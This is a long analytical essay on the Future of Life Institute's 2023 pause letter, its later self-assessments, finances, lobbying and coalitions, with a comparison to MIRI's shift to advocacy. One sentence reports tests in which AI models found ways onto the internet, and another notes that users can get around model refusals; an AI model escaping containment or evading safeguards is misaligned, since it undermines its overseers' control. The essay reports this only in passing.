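FLI may have pursued two aims from the start, a pause if it could get one and a public debate if it could not. The letter called for a government moratorium if companies refused, and three weeks later FLI published policy recommendations that did not depend on a pause. FLI could also have hoped for a pause while thinking it unlikely, and Tegmark ruled out only an "immediate" one. The early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec approached in spring 2023 mostly wanted attention for the issue and did not expect companies to stop. They were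 not speaking for FLI, but their views show that people around the letter already thought this way before its results were clear.

Tegmark may instead have restated the aim after the original one had failed. Neither the letter nor FLI's statement in May mentions a goal of making concern respectable, and in May FLI was still judging events by whether development had slowed. By September there was no pause but plenty of debate, so any organiser would have been tempted to name the debate as the goal. Tegmark's explanation also reverses part of the FAQ's argument. In March, FLI had presented competition between companies as a problem that a public commitment could solve, but by September Tegmark was giving it as the reason they had not stopped.

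Tegmark's low expectations are believable, because FLI had prepared for a refusal. His claim that legitimising concern was the "key goal" has less support, because it rests mainly on what he said six months after the letter. A draft or private message from before publication could settle whether that was the goal.

How far the letter counts as a pivot depends partly on what FLI mainly wanted from it. If FLI mainly wanted to make concern about AI respectable, the pause letter resembles its 2015 research letter, which used famous names for the same purpose. If it mainly wanted companies to stop training, the letter breaks much more sharply with its earlier work. The evidence from the time is weaker for the first motive, which best supports continuity.

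Tegmark also changed his view of how a pause would come about. In the letter, companies would stop first and write safety protocols during the pause. In the interview with Albergotti, he wanted governments to set safety standards first, which "will cause there to be a pause" while companies worked to meet them. He compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Albergotti objected that a dangerous AI system would already exist by the time anyone could test it. Tegmark replied that governments regulate even the research on dangerous viruses. When Albergotti brought up laboratory leaks, Tegmark said they were a reason for stronger rules.

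Under this plan, each system would be paused separately until its developer could show that it was safe. This is closer to Article 4b of FLI's 2022 proposals for the EU, which required an outside assessment before sale, than to a six-month halt for everyone. The plan goes further than Article 4b only where it would control research as well as sales.

### One year later

On 22 March 2024, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gave FLI's fullest assessment. He counted three developments as progress:

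- President Biden's executive order, which told AI developers to share safety test results with the US government
- the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries at a British summit committed to cooperate on safe AI
- the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, which he thought was perhaps the most significant

The declaration, the executive order and the AI Act did not require anyone to pause. The declaration created no binding duties, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The AI Act has lasted longest, but it was also the furthest along before the letter.

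Aguirre's list of failures was longer. Companies had not paused and had "if anything" sped up. The most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned", and companies had little or no legal liability when people misused their products. Companies were also "aggressively lobbying against regulation" while admitting the risks.

Aguirre concluded that safety and responsibility "will have to be imposed from the outside", by lawmakers. He presented this as a lesson from the previous twelve months, in which leading developers had shown "beyond all doubt" that their main commitment was to speed and competitive advantage. But FLI had been seeking binding rules in Brussels since 2021, so its belief in outside control was not new. He did give up the hope, expressed in the FAQ, that companies would welcome a chance to stop together.

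Aguirre called the letter's measures "more urgent than ever", but his list differs from the original. He kept outside audits, regulators, liability, public research funding and institutions to cope with disruption. He added cybersecurity standards and left out watermarking and the tracking of computing power. He also questioned whether anyone needed "vastly more complex, powerful, opaque, and uncontrollable systems", and proposed investing in controllable AI for specific problems rather than asking for another six-month pause. His objection to such systems has no time limit, so in that respect it goes further than the letter.

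He also argued that regulation protects an industry from its own accidents. Aviation grew under a federal safety regulator, he wrote, while the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island "effectively shuttered" American nuclear power. The nuclear example only partly supports him. A federal regulator had licensed that plant, so the accident is better evidence for strict and competent regulation than for regulation in general.

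Aguirre did not mention the Asilomar AI Principles or FLI's weapons campaigns, or say that the letter continued FLI's earlier work. This omission does not show that FLI saw a break, since a short article about one letter had no need to cover ten years of history. But the case for continuity therefore comes largely from outsiders comparing documents, not from FLI's own explanation of the letter.

In that month's newsletter, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), the Future of Life Institute celebrated the "years of dedication and hard work" behind the AI Act and launched a separate newsletter on autonomous weapons. It reported both next to the anniversary but didn't connect them to the letter. It also claimed less for the letter than it had in September 2023, saying that the letter was "helping propel forward discussions around AI risks".

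### The next two anniversaries

FLI appears not to have assessed the letter on its second or third anniversary. Its March 2025 newsletter, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, does not mention the letter. In it, FLI asked the Trump administration for "a targeted moratorium on developing uncontrollable AI systems", mandatory off-switches and a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion. FLI still wanted a moratorium, but now defined it by whether people could control a system rather than by comparison with GPT-4.

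The Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, the newsletter edition published on 1 April 2026, does not mention the anniversary either. It leads with a declaration of 33 principles for AI and then reports on a bill to halt construction of US data centres. No later title in the newsletter archive, up to November 2026, suggests a review of the letter. The institute may have marked either date in a talk or a social media post.

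### The 2026 calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. It wanted the world to have an option to slow or temporarily pause development. FLI responded in its *Statement* (2026), recalling that its own letter "was not heeded" and describing Anthropic's warning as an "echo". Aguirre said the companies' recognition of the need for a slowdown "should give everyone hope", and offered to work with anyone who agreed.

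FLI made Anthropic's position sound closer to its own than it was. It wrote that Anthropic had urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing, and called its own 2023 demand "a similar pause". FLI's next newsletter, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, more precisely described Anthropic and OpenAI as supporting "the option to slow down".

In July, AI company staff published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), including Amodei, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, none of whom was among the prominent signatories of the pause letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. *Frontier Lab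 Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi supporting the request, described it as preparation for future coordination. The institute called the letter "another step in the right direction" and noted that it came three years after its own.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk soon agreed. Of the two, only Musk had signed the pause letter. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) described the three steps in Amodei's plan: permanent access for independent evaluators, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed immediately to only the first step, which would not by itself slow AI development.

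| Call | Main request | Did it ask developers to slow down at once? |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yes, by stopping |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Create an option to slow or pause | No |
| Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, June 2026 | Set up an international body able to slow development when needed | No |
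| AI company staff, July 2026 | Develop the tools to slow development | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Improve AI capabilities more slowly | Yes, but without a halt |

FLI seems not to have responded separately to Amodei's essay. Later that month it welcomed world leaders' calls for "pacing", but said the situation required "practical solutions". On 28 September its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement from heads of state by calling for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. FLI was therefore still asking for more than most of those who now agreed with it in principle.

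None of this shows that the companies were following FLI's lead. FLI's 2026 remarks in effect claim that it raised the idea first. Anthropic's stated reason was recursive self-improvement, and Amodei also pointed to recent tests in which AI models had found ways onto the internet. Both concerns came from developments well after the pause letter.

### A sceptic's account

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, concluded in June 2026 that the letter's fears had not come true. Three years on, "humans are still around" and US unemployment was 4.3%. This is a weak test, because the signatories asked whether society should risk losing control or automating all jobs, and didn't say when either would happen. Unemployment can also stay low while some groups of workers lose out.

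The group's argument against a global pause is stronger. Every government and company with the necessary technology would have to take part, but each could gain a military or commercial advantage by continuing in secret. Even if others caught a large state cheating, they could not force it to stop. A pause that worked would need worldwide surveillance of computing. The group thought the verification research Anthropic had promised would not solve this, because the hard part is getting rival states to commit.

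Tegmark had answered in the Semafor interview that each government has its own reason to restrain its companies, because a superintelligent system could overthrow that government. He thought the Chinese Communist Party in particular was "terrified" of this. If he is right, a state gains nothing by secretly building a system it cannot control.

The two sides disagree about what a state would gain by being first. Tegmark's argument works best for a system that everyone knows to be uncontrollable, while the sceptics' argument works best for less powerful systems, where being ahead is still an advantage. Tegmark compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog, where "nobody knows exactly where the edge is". That uncertainty supports the sceptics' argument, because a government may believe it can safely go a little further than its rivals.

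### Why the assessments do not measure the letter's effect

To measure the letter's effect, FLI would have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without it. Its assessments mostly list what came afterwards, and several other things were influencing politicians at the same time.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 days before the letter. Politicians who held hearings that spring may have been reacting to the letter, to GPT-4 or to the hundreds of articles about both. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction, which company leaders signed. In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* welcomed a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, mentioned that risk. She was quoting the May statement, not the pause letter.

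The AI Act is the clearest case of this problem. National governments had added general-purpose AI to their version before the letter existed, so any influence FLI had on that addition came from its earlier lobbying. Members of the European Parliament cited the letter when they asked for rules on foundation models, which is better evidence of an effect than timing alone, but they were revising a law that already covered much of the subject.

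The polling evidence is also inconclusive. Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", and cited one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A single poll cannot show a change. Pollsters would have to ask comparable groups the same question before and after the letter, and even then the difference could be due to GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed more than 25,000 newsletter subscribers in March 2023 and more than 40,000 that September, but only 44,000 by March 2025. The letter may have brought FLI a large new audience in 2023, but a general surge of interest in AI would explain the growth equally well. The figures are also not very reliable, since three editions from 2026 give 70,000, then 60,000, then 50,000.

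Even if a company had paused, the letter might not have been the reason. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI, the company most directly affected by a limit at GPT-4's level, was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Although this looked a little like compliance, Altman was criticising the letter at the time, and a company may delay training its next model because of cost, hardware or research.

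The letter could also have done harm that FLI had little reason to record. A demand that companies were almost certain to refuse may have made it easier to dismiss milder proposals from other people worried about AI. Measuring that harm would require the same missing comparison.

In 2026 Tegmark said he had seen US policymaking change more in three months than in the previous ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Dangerously close*. Taken literally, this means US policymaking changed less in the months after the pause letter than in mid-2026, although in March 2024 FLI had described the letter's first year as one of "unprecedented momentum".

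## What changed at the institute, and when?

Vitalik Buterin, FLI's largest donor and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, believes that FLI pivoted. On 13 March 2026 he wrote on X that it had made "cultural and political action" its "primary method". FLI's money, demands and allies have all changed since 2021, but at different times, and some of the changes came before ChatGPT's release.

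### Buterin's complaint

Buterin's gift to FLI was much larger than he had planned. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge number of tokens without asking, to use his name in their marketing, according to Malwa's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became...* (2026). He sold what he could and split the rest between FLI and CryptoRelief, which funded medical infrastructure in India. Because few people traded the tokens, he expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million from its half. By his account, it raised about $500 million.

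According to Buterin, FLI had shown him a roadmap covering all the major extreme risks, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, along with "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives" (epistemics here means how well a society works out what is true). He called the later approach "quite different". FLI justified it to him by arguing that AGI was advancing quickly and that somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

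He disagreed with both the change and the new approach. FLI wanted AI models and machines for making biological material to refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile" because users can get around such limits. He feared that it would lead to a ban on open-source AI, and then to support for one "good-guy" company dominating the world. He also expected governments to exempt their national security agencies, which he saw as a source of the danger, from any rules.

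Buterin is a good source on what FLI told him before he donated, but he also had a reason to stress his distance from it. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes him responding to posts that kept linking him to FLI's policies. Neither EtherWorld nor Malwa dates the pivot, so his account is hard to test. He also praised FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, published nine days earlier, which is itself cultural and political action. So he seems to object to some of FLI's politics more than to politics in general.

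FLI had not answered a request for comment when Malwa's article came out. FLI's *Finances* web page calls the gift "unconditional" and says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Buterin's criticism was that FLI had changed, not that it had broken the terms of the gift, so these statements don't address it.

FLI kept its broad roadmap after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 it published a simulation of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and in early 2024 it joined The Elders in an open letter on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Buterin's claim about method is more plausible than any claim that FLI abandoned its other subjects.

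### Where the money went

FLI received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, up from less than $500,000 in 2020, according to ProPublica's record of its tax filings. The tokens lost value before FLI could sell them all, and it reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets that year. Subtracting the loss leaves about $547 million, so Buterin's estimate is roughly right.

Most of this money left FLI within two years. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* shows $372.7 million in grants in 2022 and a further $150.8 million lost on investments. Net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million.

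Nearly all the grants went to organisations with the same leaders. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt found that FLI moved $368 million to three bodies between 11 and 30 December 2022, according to Blockchain News' *Future of Life Institute's $368 Million Fund Allocation*. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn governed all three. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation. It dates both grants to 2025, which must be a mistake, because Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* records the $25 million as income in 2022, and FLI's grants for all of 2025 came to only $26.7 million. If Weiss-Blatt's total is correct, the third body received about $180 million.

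The transfers began 11 days after ChatGPT's release, probably by coincidence, since foundations of this size take longer than that to plan and set up.

Some of the money has since come back to FLI. Lightcone gave it $45.2 million in 2025, about 99% of its income that year, according to its *Financial Statements*. FLI describes these reserves as "funds functioning as an endowment". In effect, a 2021 gift was still funding almost everything FLI did in 2025.

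The table combines the tax filings with FLI's accounts, including Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

| Year | Total spending | Grants to charities | Everything else | Grants as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $379.0m | $372.7m | $6.3m | 98% |
| 2023 | $16.3m | $9.9m | $6.5m | 60% |
| 2024 | $17.4m | $7.3m | $10.1m | 42% |
| 2025 | $46.2m | $26.7m | $19.5m | 58% |

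FLI's spending on its own work, excluding grants and management costs, rose only about 6% in 2023, the year of the pause letter, from $5.1 million to $5.4 million. If Weiss-Blatt's figure is right, FLI's other grants totalled less than $5 million in 2022 and roughly doubled in 2023. An organisation turning from funding research to campaigning would normally increase spending on its own work faster than its grants. FLI's non-grant spending then tripled between 2023 and 2025.

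The way FLI divided its spending also looks more like growth than a pivot. In 2018 it spent three quarters of its money on research projects and at most 12% on any other category. In 2025 it spent 58% on grants and 12.5% on marketing and communications. But that 12.5% came to $5.8 million, at least about 16 times what FLI spent on marketing and communications in 2018.

These shares have a serious weakness, because grants do not necessarily fund research. For example, FLI has offered up to $5 million for projects against the concentration of power, and its accounts do not divide grants by purpose. Related bodies, such as Future of Life Action and Research, where Aguirre is a board member, may also pay for advocacy that does not appear in FLI's accounts. In the notes to its 2025 accounts, FLI still describes its work as giving grants to AI research teams and does not mention campaigning, although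 it spent $17.6 million that year on programmes other than grants.

### Staff and lobbying

FLI reported no salaries from 2014 to 2020, but it had people working on policy, such as Jessica Cussins in 2018, so it presumably paid them as contractors or through another organisation. Its 2021 filing lists pay for only two people. Jared Brown, the director of US and international policy, received $124,136, twice as much as Aguirre.

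Total salaries rose from $0.2 million in 2021 to $2.1 million in 2022, when FLI also listed a director of policy and a director of communications, outreach and operations. ChatGPT came out with only a month of 2022 left. Salaries then grew more slowly, to $2.6 million in 2023 and $2.8 million in 2024. Payroll, a slightly broader measure, rose from $3.6 million in 2024 to $5.0 million in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide to the number of staff, because FLI may have hired more senior people or raised pay. FLI claimed more than 35 full-time staff in 2026, but a yearly count would be much better evidence.

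The US lobbying records also begin before ChatGPT. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021 and spending bills for 2021, 2022 and 2023. FLI hired the law firm Dentons for this work. The firm's filings add up to about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki, which compiles such disclosures. FLI has also joined the EU's transparency register and filed its accounts with the German parliament's lobbying register.

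Lobbying is therefore unlikely to be the pivot, since FLI was doing it earlier and spent little on it. An advertising campaign that FLI began in 2026 has a budget nearly 18 times the total reported in all the Dentons filings.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Fourteen months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (27 May 2024) still supported a pause on "frontier AI experiments", meaning new training runs for the most advanced systems. It added a call for a moratorium of "at least 15 years" on superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The moratorium would then continue until developers could provide "provable safety guarantees" and people around the world had taken part in the decision.

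FLI also gave the concentration of power as much prominence as extreme risk. A year earlier, critics at DAIR had accused the pause letter of ignoring the concentration of power. FLI now opposed both government surveillance and "giant AI corporations creating stifling near-monopolies".

The next demand came in a statement published in autumn 2025. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters now shows 134,015 signatures for the statement, more than four times the pause letter's total.

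Under the second condition, the ban would stay if most people did not want a superintelligent system, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. The pause letter's signatories had asked only for confidence that a system's effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

By the test used earlier, the 2025 prohibition is a different demand from the pause, rather than simply a stricter version of it. A company could observe a six-month pause and keep superintelligence as its goal, while under the prohibition it could go on training models far more capable than GPT-4, as long as none of them amounted to superintelligence. The prohibition therefore restricts developers less at first but rules out what FLI says many of them are trying to build. Both demands differ from anything FLI asked of developers before 2023.

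*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the prohibition as one of 33 principles. Some of the others are about present harm to children, jobs and privacy. The declaration also opposes legal personhood for AI systems and calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI that causes catastrophic harm.

In 2017 the Asilomar participants agreed that systems designed to improve themselves rapidly needed strict safety measures. In 2026 the signatories said that nobody should design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". A developer who built such a system under strict safety measures would therefore meet the Asilomar principle but break the new one. But the last item on the 2026 list, "AI loyalty", is an idea FLI had already promoted in 2022.

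### Different allies

FLI produced the declaration in much the same way as the Asilomar principles. It again held a meeting in January, this time in New Orleans from the 26th to the 28th (Future of Life Institute, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). Participants wrote the text at several workshops and ratified it together (Hardin, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, 2026).

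The guests were different from those in 2017, when the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind attended. Company leaders gave FLI much of its authority in those years. Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman signed the 2017 letter on weapons, and DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge as an organisation. The organisations behind the 2026 declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

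Both had already signed the 2025 statement, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Branson, the actor Stephen Fry and five Nobel laureates. *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject.

FLI kept some of its earlier allies. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both the 2017 letter on weapons and the 2026 declaration. Suleyman signed too, and he is the hardest to fit into a simple story in which the industry left and the public arrived. But FLI no longer takes money from AI companies, including the company of Musk, its first big donor.

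The new coalition began before 2026. In October 2023 FLI published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth network, on licensing AI and dealing with its present harms. In January 2024, less than a year after the pause letter, it began a campaign to ban deepfakes with the union SAG-AFTRA, Encode Justice, the religious group Christian Partnership and others, according to FLI's timeline.

Such allies have their own aims. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, supported only the "spirit" of the declaration. In a supplementary statement, it asked for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, and warned against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable. FLI had not made collective bargaining part of its case in 2015 or 2017, when it was mostly trying to persuade researchers.

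FLI also began paying to reach voters. In February 2026 it launched "Protect What's Human", a campaign of up to $8 million starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign would take the debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley". The advertisements are about work and family, and include the claim that a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". Aguirre denied that the campaign was against technology, calling it "pro-human".

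A month later Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. In 2018 FLI had persuaded California's legislature to endorse a list of principles, but now it was helping a state government deal with the effects of particular products.

FLI had bought advertising before, for its "Before It Controls Us" campaign ahead of the UK's AI summit in 2023. The newer campaign stands out for its size and its focus on voters in an election year. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed FLI's work as "doomerism" that would help China.

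### The changes in order

| Date | What changed | Change | Closest precedent at FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Scale | Buterin's gift; first salaries; Brussels office | Musk's $10 million in 2015 |
| 2021–2022 | Demands | Legal duties for all general-purpose AI in the EU | 2020 letter to the Commission |
| 2022 | Scale | Salaries reach $2.1 million; most of the gift moves to related bodies | None |
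| March 2023 | Demands, targets | Pause in training above GPT-4's level | None for general AI |
| October 2023 | Allies | Joint letter with a youth network | Letters with academics |
| Autumn 2023 | Methods | Advertising before the UK summit | *Slaughterbots*, 2017 |
| January 2024 | Allies | Deepfakes campaign with unions and religious groups | Stop Killer Robots coalition |
| May 2024 | Demands | Moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years | Pause letter |
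| 2024–2025 | Scale | Spending other than grants triples | Growth in 2021–2022 |
| Autumn 2025 | Demands | Prohibition until science and the public agree | 2024 position |
| February–March 2026 | Methods, allies | Advertising to voters in five states; Pro-Human Declaration | 2023 advertising; Asilomar |

### Three explanations

The explanation that FLI was always an advocate and simply grew fits much of the record, but it does not explain why its demands changed. Open Philanthropy called FLI a "research and outreach organization" when it gave $100,000 for general support, and FLI had made films, written open letters and lobbied lawmakers before ChatGPT. The share of its budget going to marketing in 2025 was not unusual by its own standards. But if an organisation that wanted more safety research had ten times the money, it would ask for more of that research. A larger budget alone would not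 lead it to ask for a ban instead.

A second possibility is that the 2021 donation enabled a pivot. If it did, the first changes should appear in 2021 and 2022 and be ones that require money. This fits what happened in those years, when FLI began paying salaries, opened an office in Brussels and launched a $25 million grant programme on existential risks. However, Malwa gives only the year of the gift, so FLI may not yet have been able to spend the money when Mark Brakel joined in May 2021.

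The donation may also have made FLI freer to offend people, though there is no evidence that it held back a call for a pause to keep a donor happy. An organisation with its own endowment can more easily attack the industry its donors come from, and FLI says the gift "helps guarantee the independence" it needs. Before 2021, it had relied heavily on Musk and on Open Philanthropy, which had worried that concern about AI might lead to counterproductive regulation. But in 2022, when it had hundreds of millions of dollars, FLI was still warning the EU against slowing AI development.

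According to the third explanation, ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off the pivot, so new demands should have appeared soon after November 2022. The pause letter, which used GPT-4 as its threshold, fits this explanation best. The new allies and the first advertising followed within a year. The staff and lobbying fit it badly because they were already in place. The flat spending of 2023 is only weak evidence against it, because an open letter costs almost nothing to publish.

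The timing of the later growth suggests that the AI companies' political activity was another cause. FLI told Buterin that it had to counter the companies' lobbying, and Aguirre complained about that lobbying in his one-year assessment of the pause letter. When FLI announced its 2026 advertising, it pointed to the money that industry-backed political committees were putting into that year's elections. On FLI's own reasoning, the campaign was a response to this activity as well as to what the companies' models could do.

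Buterin's money best explains the change in FLI's scale, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explain the change in its demands. FLI could have published the pause letter without the money, since volunteers had run its earlier letters, but it could not have paid for the 2026 campaign, whose budget is 17 times everything FLI spent in 2020. Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, FLI would still have had its Brussels office and its amendments to the AI Act, but it would have been much less likely to call in March 2023 for a halt to training the most powerful models. Its methods and allies changed more gradually, from late 2023 onwards, and those changes required both the money and the models.

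If Buterin meant the turn to voters, unions and churches, the pivot he described happened in 2023–2026, well after his donation, but if he meant the hiring of policy staff, it began in the year he donated. The roadmap FLI showed him in 2021 could show which of these changes it already intended. Minutes of FLI's board meetings from late 2022 and early 2023 would be more useful, because they might show whether anyone had proposed a pause before GPT-4 came out.

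## What does this one case show about other AI safety organisations?

FLI's history shows that not every prominent advocate of 2023 had switched from research to advocacy, but it does not show how many had. At least one well-known research organisation did switch and publicly explained why, while several newer organisations started as campaigns.

### How researchers saw slowing AI in 2022

Three months before the pause letter, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared extinction from AI so rarely tried to slow it down. She wrote that plans to do so had "historically been dismissed and ignored". In her sketch of the conversation around her, one group spends a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and gives up because it is too hard. When someone then suggests stopping other people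 from building a dangerous one, the group rejects this as unrealistic because too many people would have to cooperate. Grace objected that her colleagues met huge technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated huge political obstacles as a reason to drop the subject.

She had collected their objections. Some were strategic:

- A slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, leaving reckless developers ahead.
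- Regulators would not understand advanced AI well enough to control it.
- Campaigning against AI companies would betray friends who worked there, whose goodwill helped to keep safety on the companies' agendas.

Other motives were more personal. Some people hoped AI would greatly extend their lives, and a delay might take away that chance. Others disliked looking like Luddites or felt that obstructing someone else's project was hostile. Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo". She thought the phrase "slow down AI" made people imagine sabotage or terrorism, when it could just as well mean lobbying companies to agree on when to pause.

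She answered that societies restrain valuable technologies all the time, and gave nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research as examples. She also cited the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which FLI used as a precedent three months later.

Grace described only one part of the field. She called her view a "one-person window" into a large community and said people in Washington might think differently. She also acknowledged that researchers tried to avoid speeding AI up and had plans to coordinate a slowdown later, but she found no effort to slow it now.

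The essay appeared 22 days after ChatGPT's release, but Grace had been arguing about the subject for "many months" and had noticed that others had recently come to agree with her, so opinion in her circle was probably moving before ChatGPT came out. FLI also fits her description, because it had not yet called for a general slowdown in AI development in any of its letters or position papers.

### MIRI's change of strategy

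The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case of a research organisation that turned to advocacy. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had spent most of its time on alignment research and outreach to technical audiences, but that policy and communications would now probably rank above research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By May, it described its objective as convincing major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

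MIRI moved away from alignment research in stages. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its alignment programme in late 2020 and 2021, and began to turn towards governance research and raising awareness in 2023. The first step came after a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020. For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and supported its existing research on a smaller scale.

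One of the surviving programmes was Agent Foundations, which did theoretical work on how highly capable AI systems would reason and pursue goals. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that this team would be "parting ways" with it at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. However, Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its "strategy pivot", and that he had been out of work for over a month without finding new funding.

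In place of this research, MIRI set up a technical governance team and enlarged its communications staff. It also began work on a book and an online introduction to AI risk. US tax law limits how much charities like MIRI can lobby, so MIRI planned to work closely with organisations that had more freedom to do so.

MIRI said it made the change partly because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also become slightly more hopeful about policy, because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had thought they would. An article by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was TIME magazine's most visited page for a week in 2023. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present how likely they thought an AI doomsday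 was. MIRI still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

In this explanation, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are important only to MIRI's turn to advocacy. MIRI was already cutting back its research two years before ChatGPT because the research was not working. The new models and the public reaction to them then gave it an opportunity to do advocacy instead. A history that begins in November 2022 would make the two changes look like one decision.

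MIRI credited public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, with helping to change the debate. Surprisingly, it did not list FLI's pause letter, although the title of Yudkowsky's article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", looks like a reply to it. The letter may have influenced MIRI indirectly, but the reasons MIRI gave do not support the idea that FLI started the turn.

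### Why MIRI's change counts as a pivot

MIRI's budget was roughly constant, so its new work on communications and policy had to replace something else. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. In December 2024, MIRI told supporters that it did not know how many funders of its alignment research would want to support communications and policy. FLI had an endowment, so it did not face that problem.

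MIRI still wanted humanity to get safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but its methods, demands and targets changed. An AI company could have ignored MIRI's mathematical research or learned from it without slowing down, but it could not meet a demand to shut down frontier development and continue as before.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, who helped with the strategy update, added a dissenting footnote. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term. She wanted technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers, rather than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Readers of MIRI's post on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly welcomed the change, though one asked whether staff recruited for technical work could do policy. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but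 succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". These objections only make sense if MIRI was giving something up. FLI wrote its position papers on the EU law in addition to making grants, so nobody had the same reason to object to them.

MIRI is an unusual case too, because it has changed direction so often. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 it turned to the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in extreme risks and better reasoning, and it did not make Agent Foundations its focus until 2013. So even MIRI had already tried to influence a wider group as well as doing research. Other research groups had changed direction less often and may have found it harder to do so.

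### A careers adviser and a funder

MIRI's candour is rare, and the evidence for other established organisations is weaker. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours now has a guide to advocacy jobs, *AI safety advocacy*. It covers building coalitions, organising protests and boycotts, and getting people to call their elected representatives, and gives the 2025 campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws as an example. The guide shows that 80,000 Hours considers advocacy a serious career, but not when it reached that view or whether it now recommends research less strongly.

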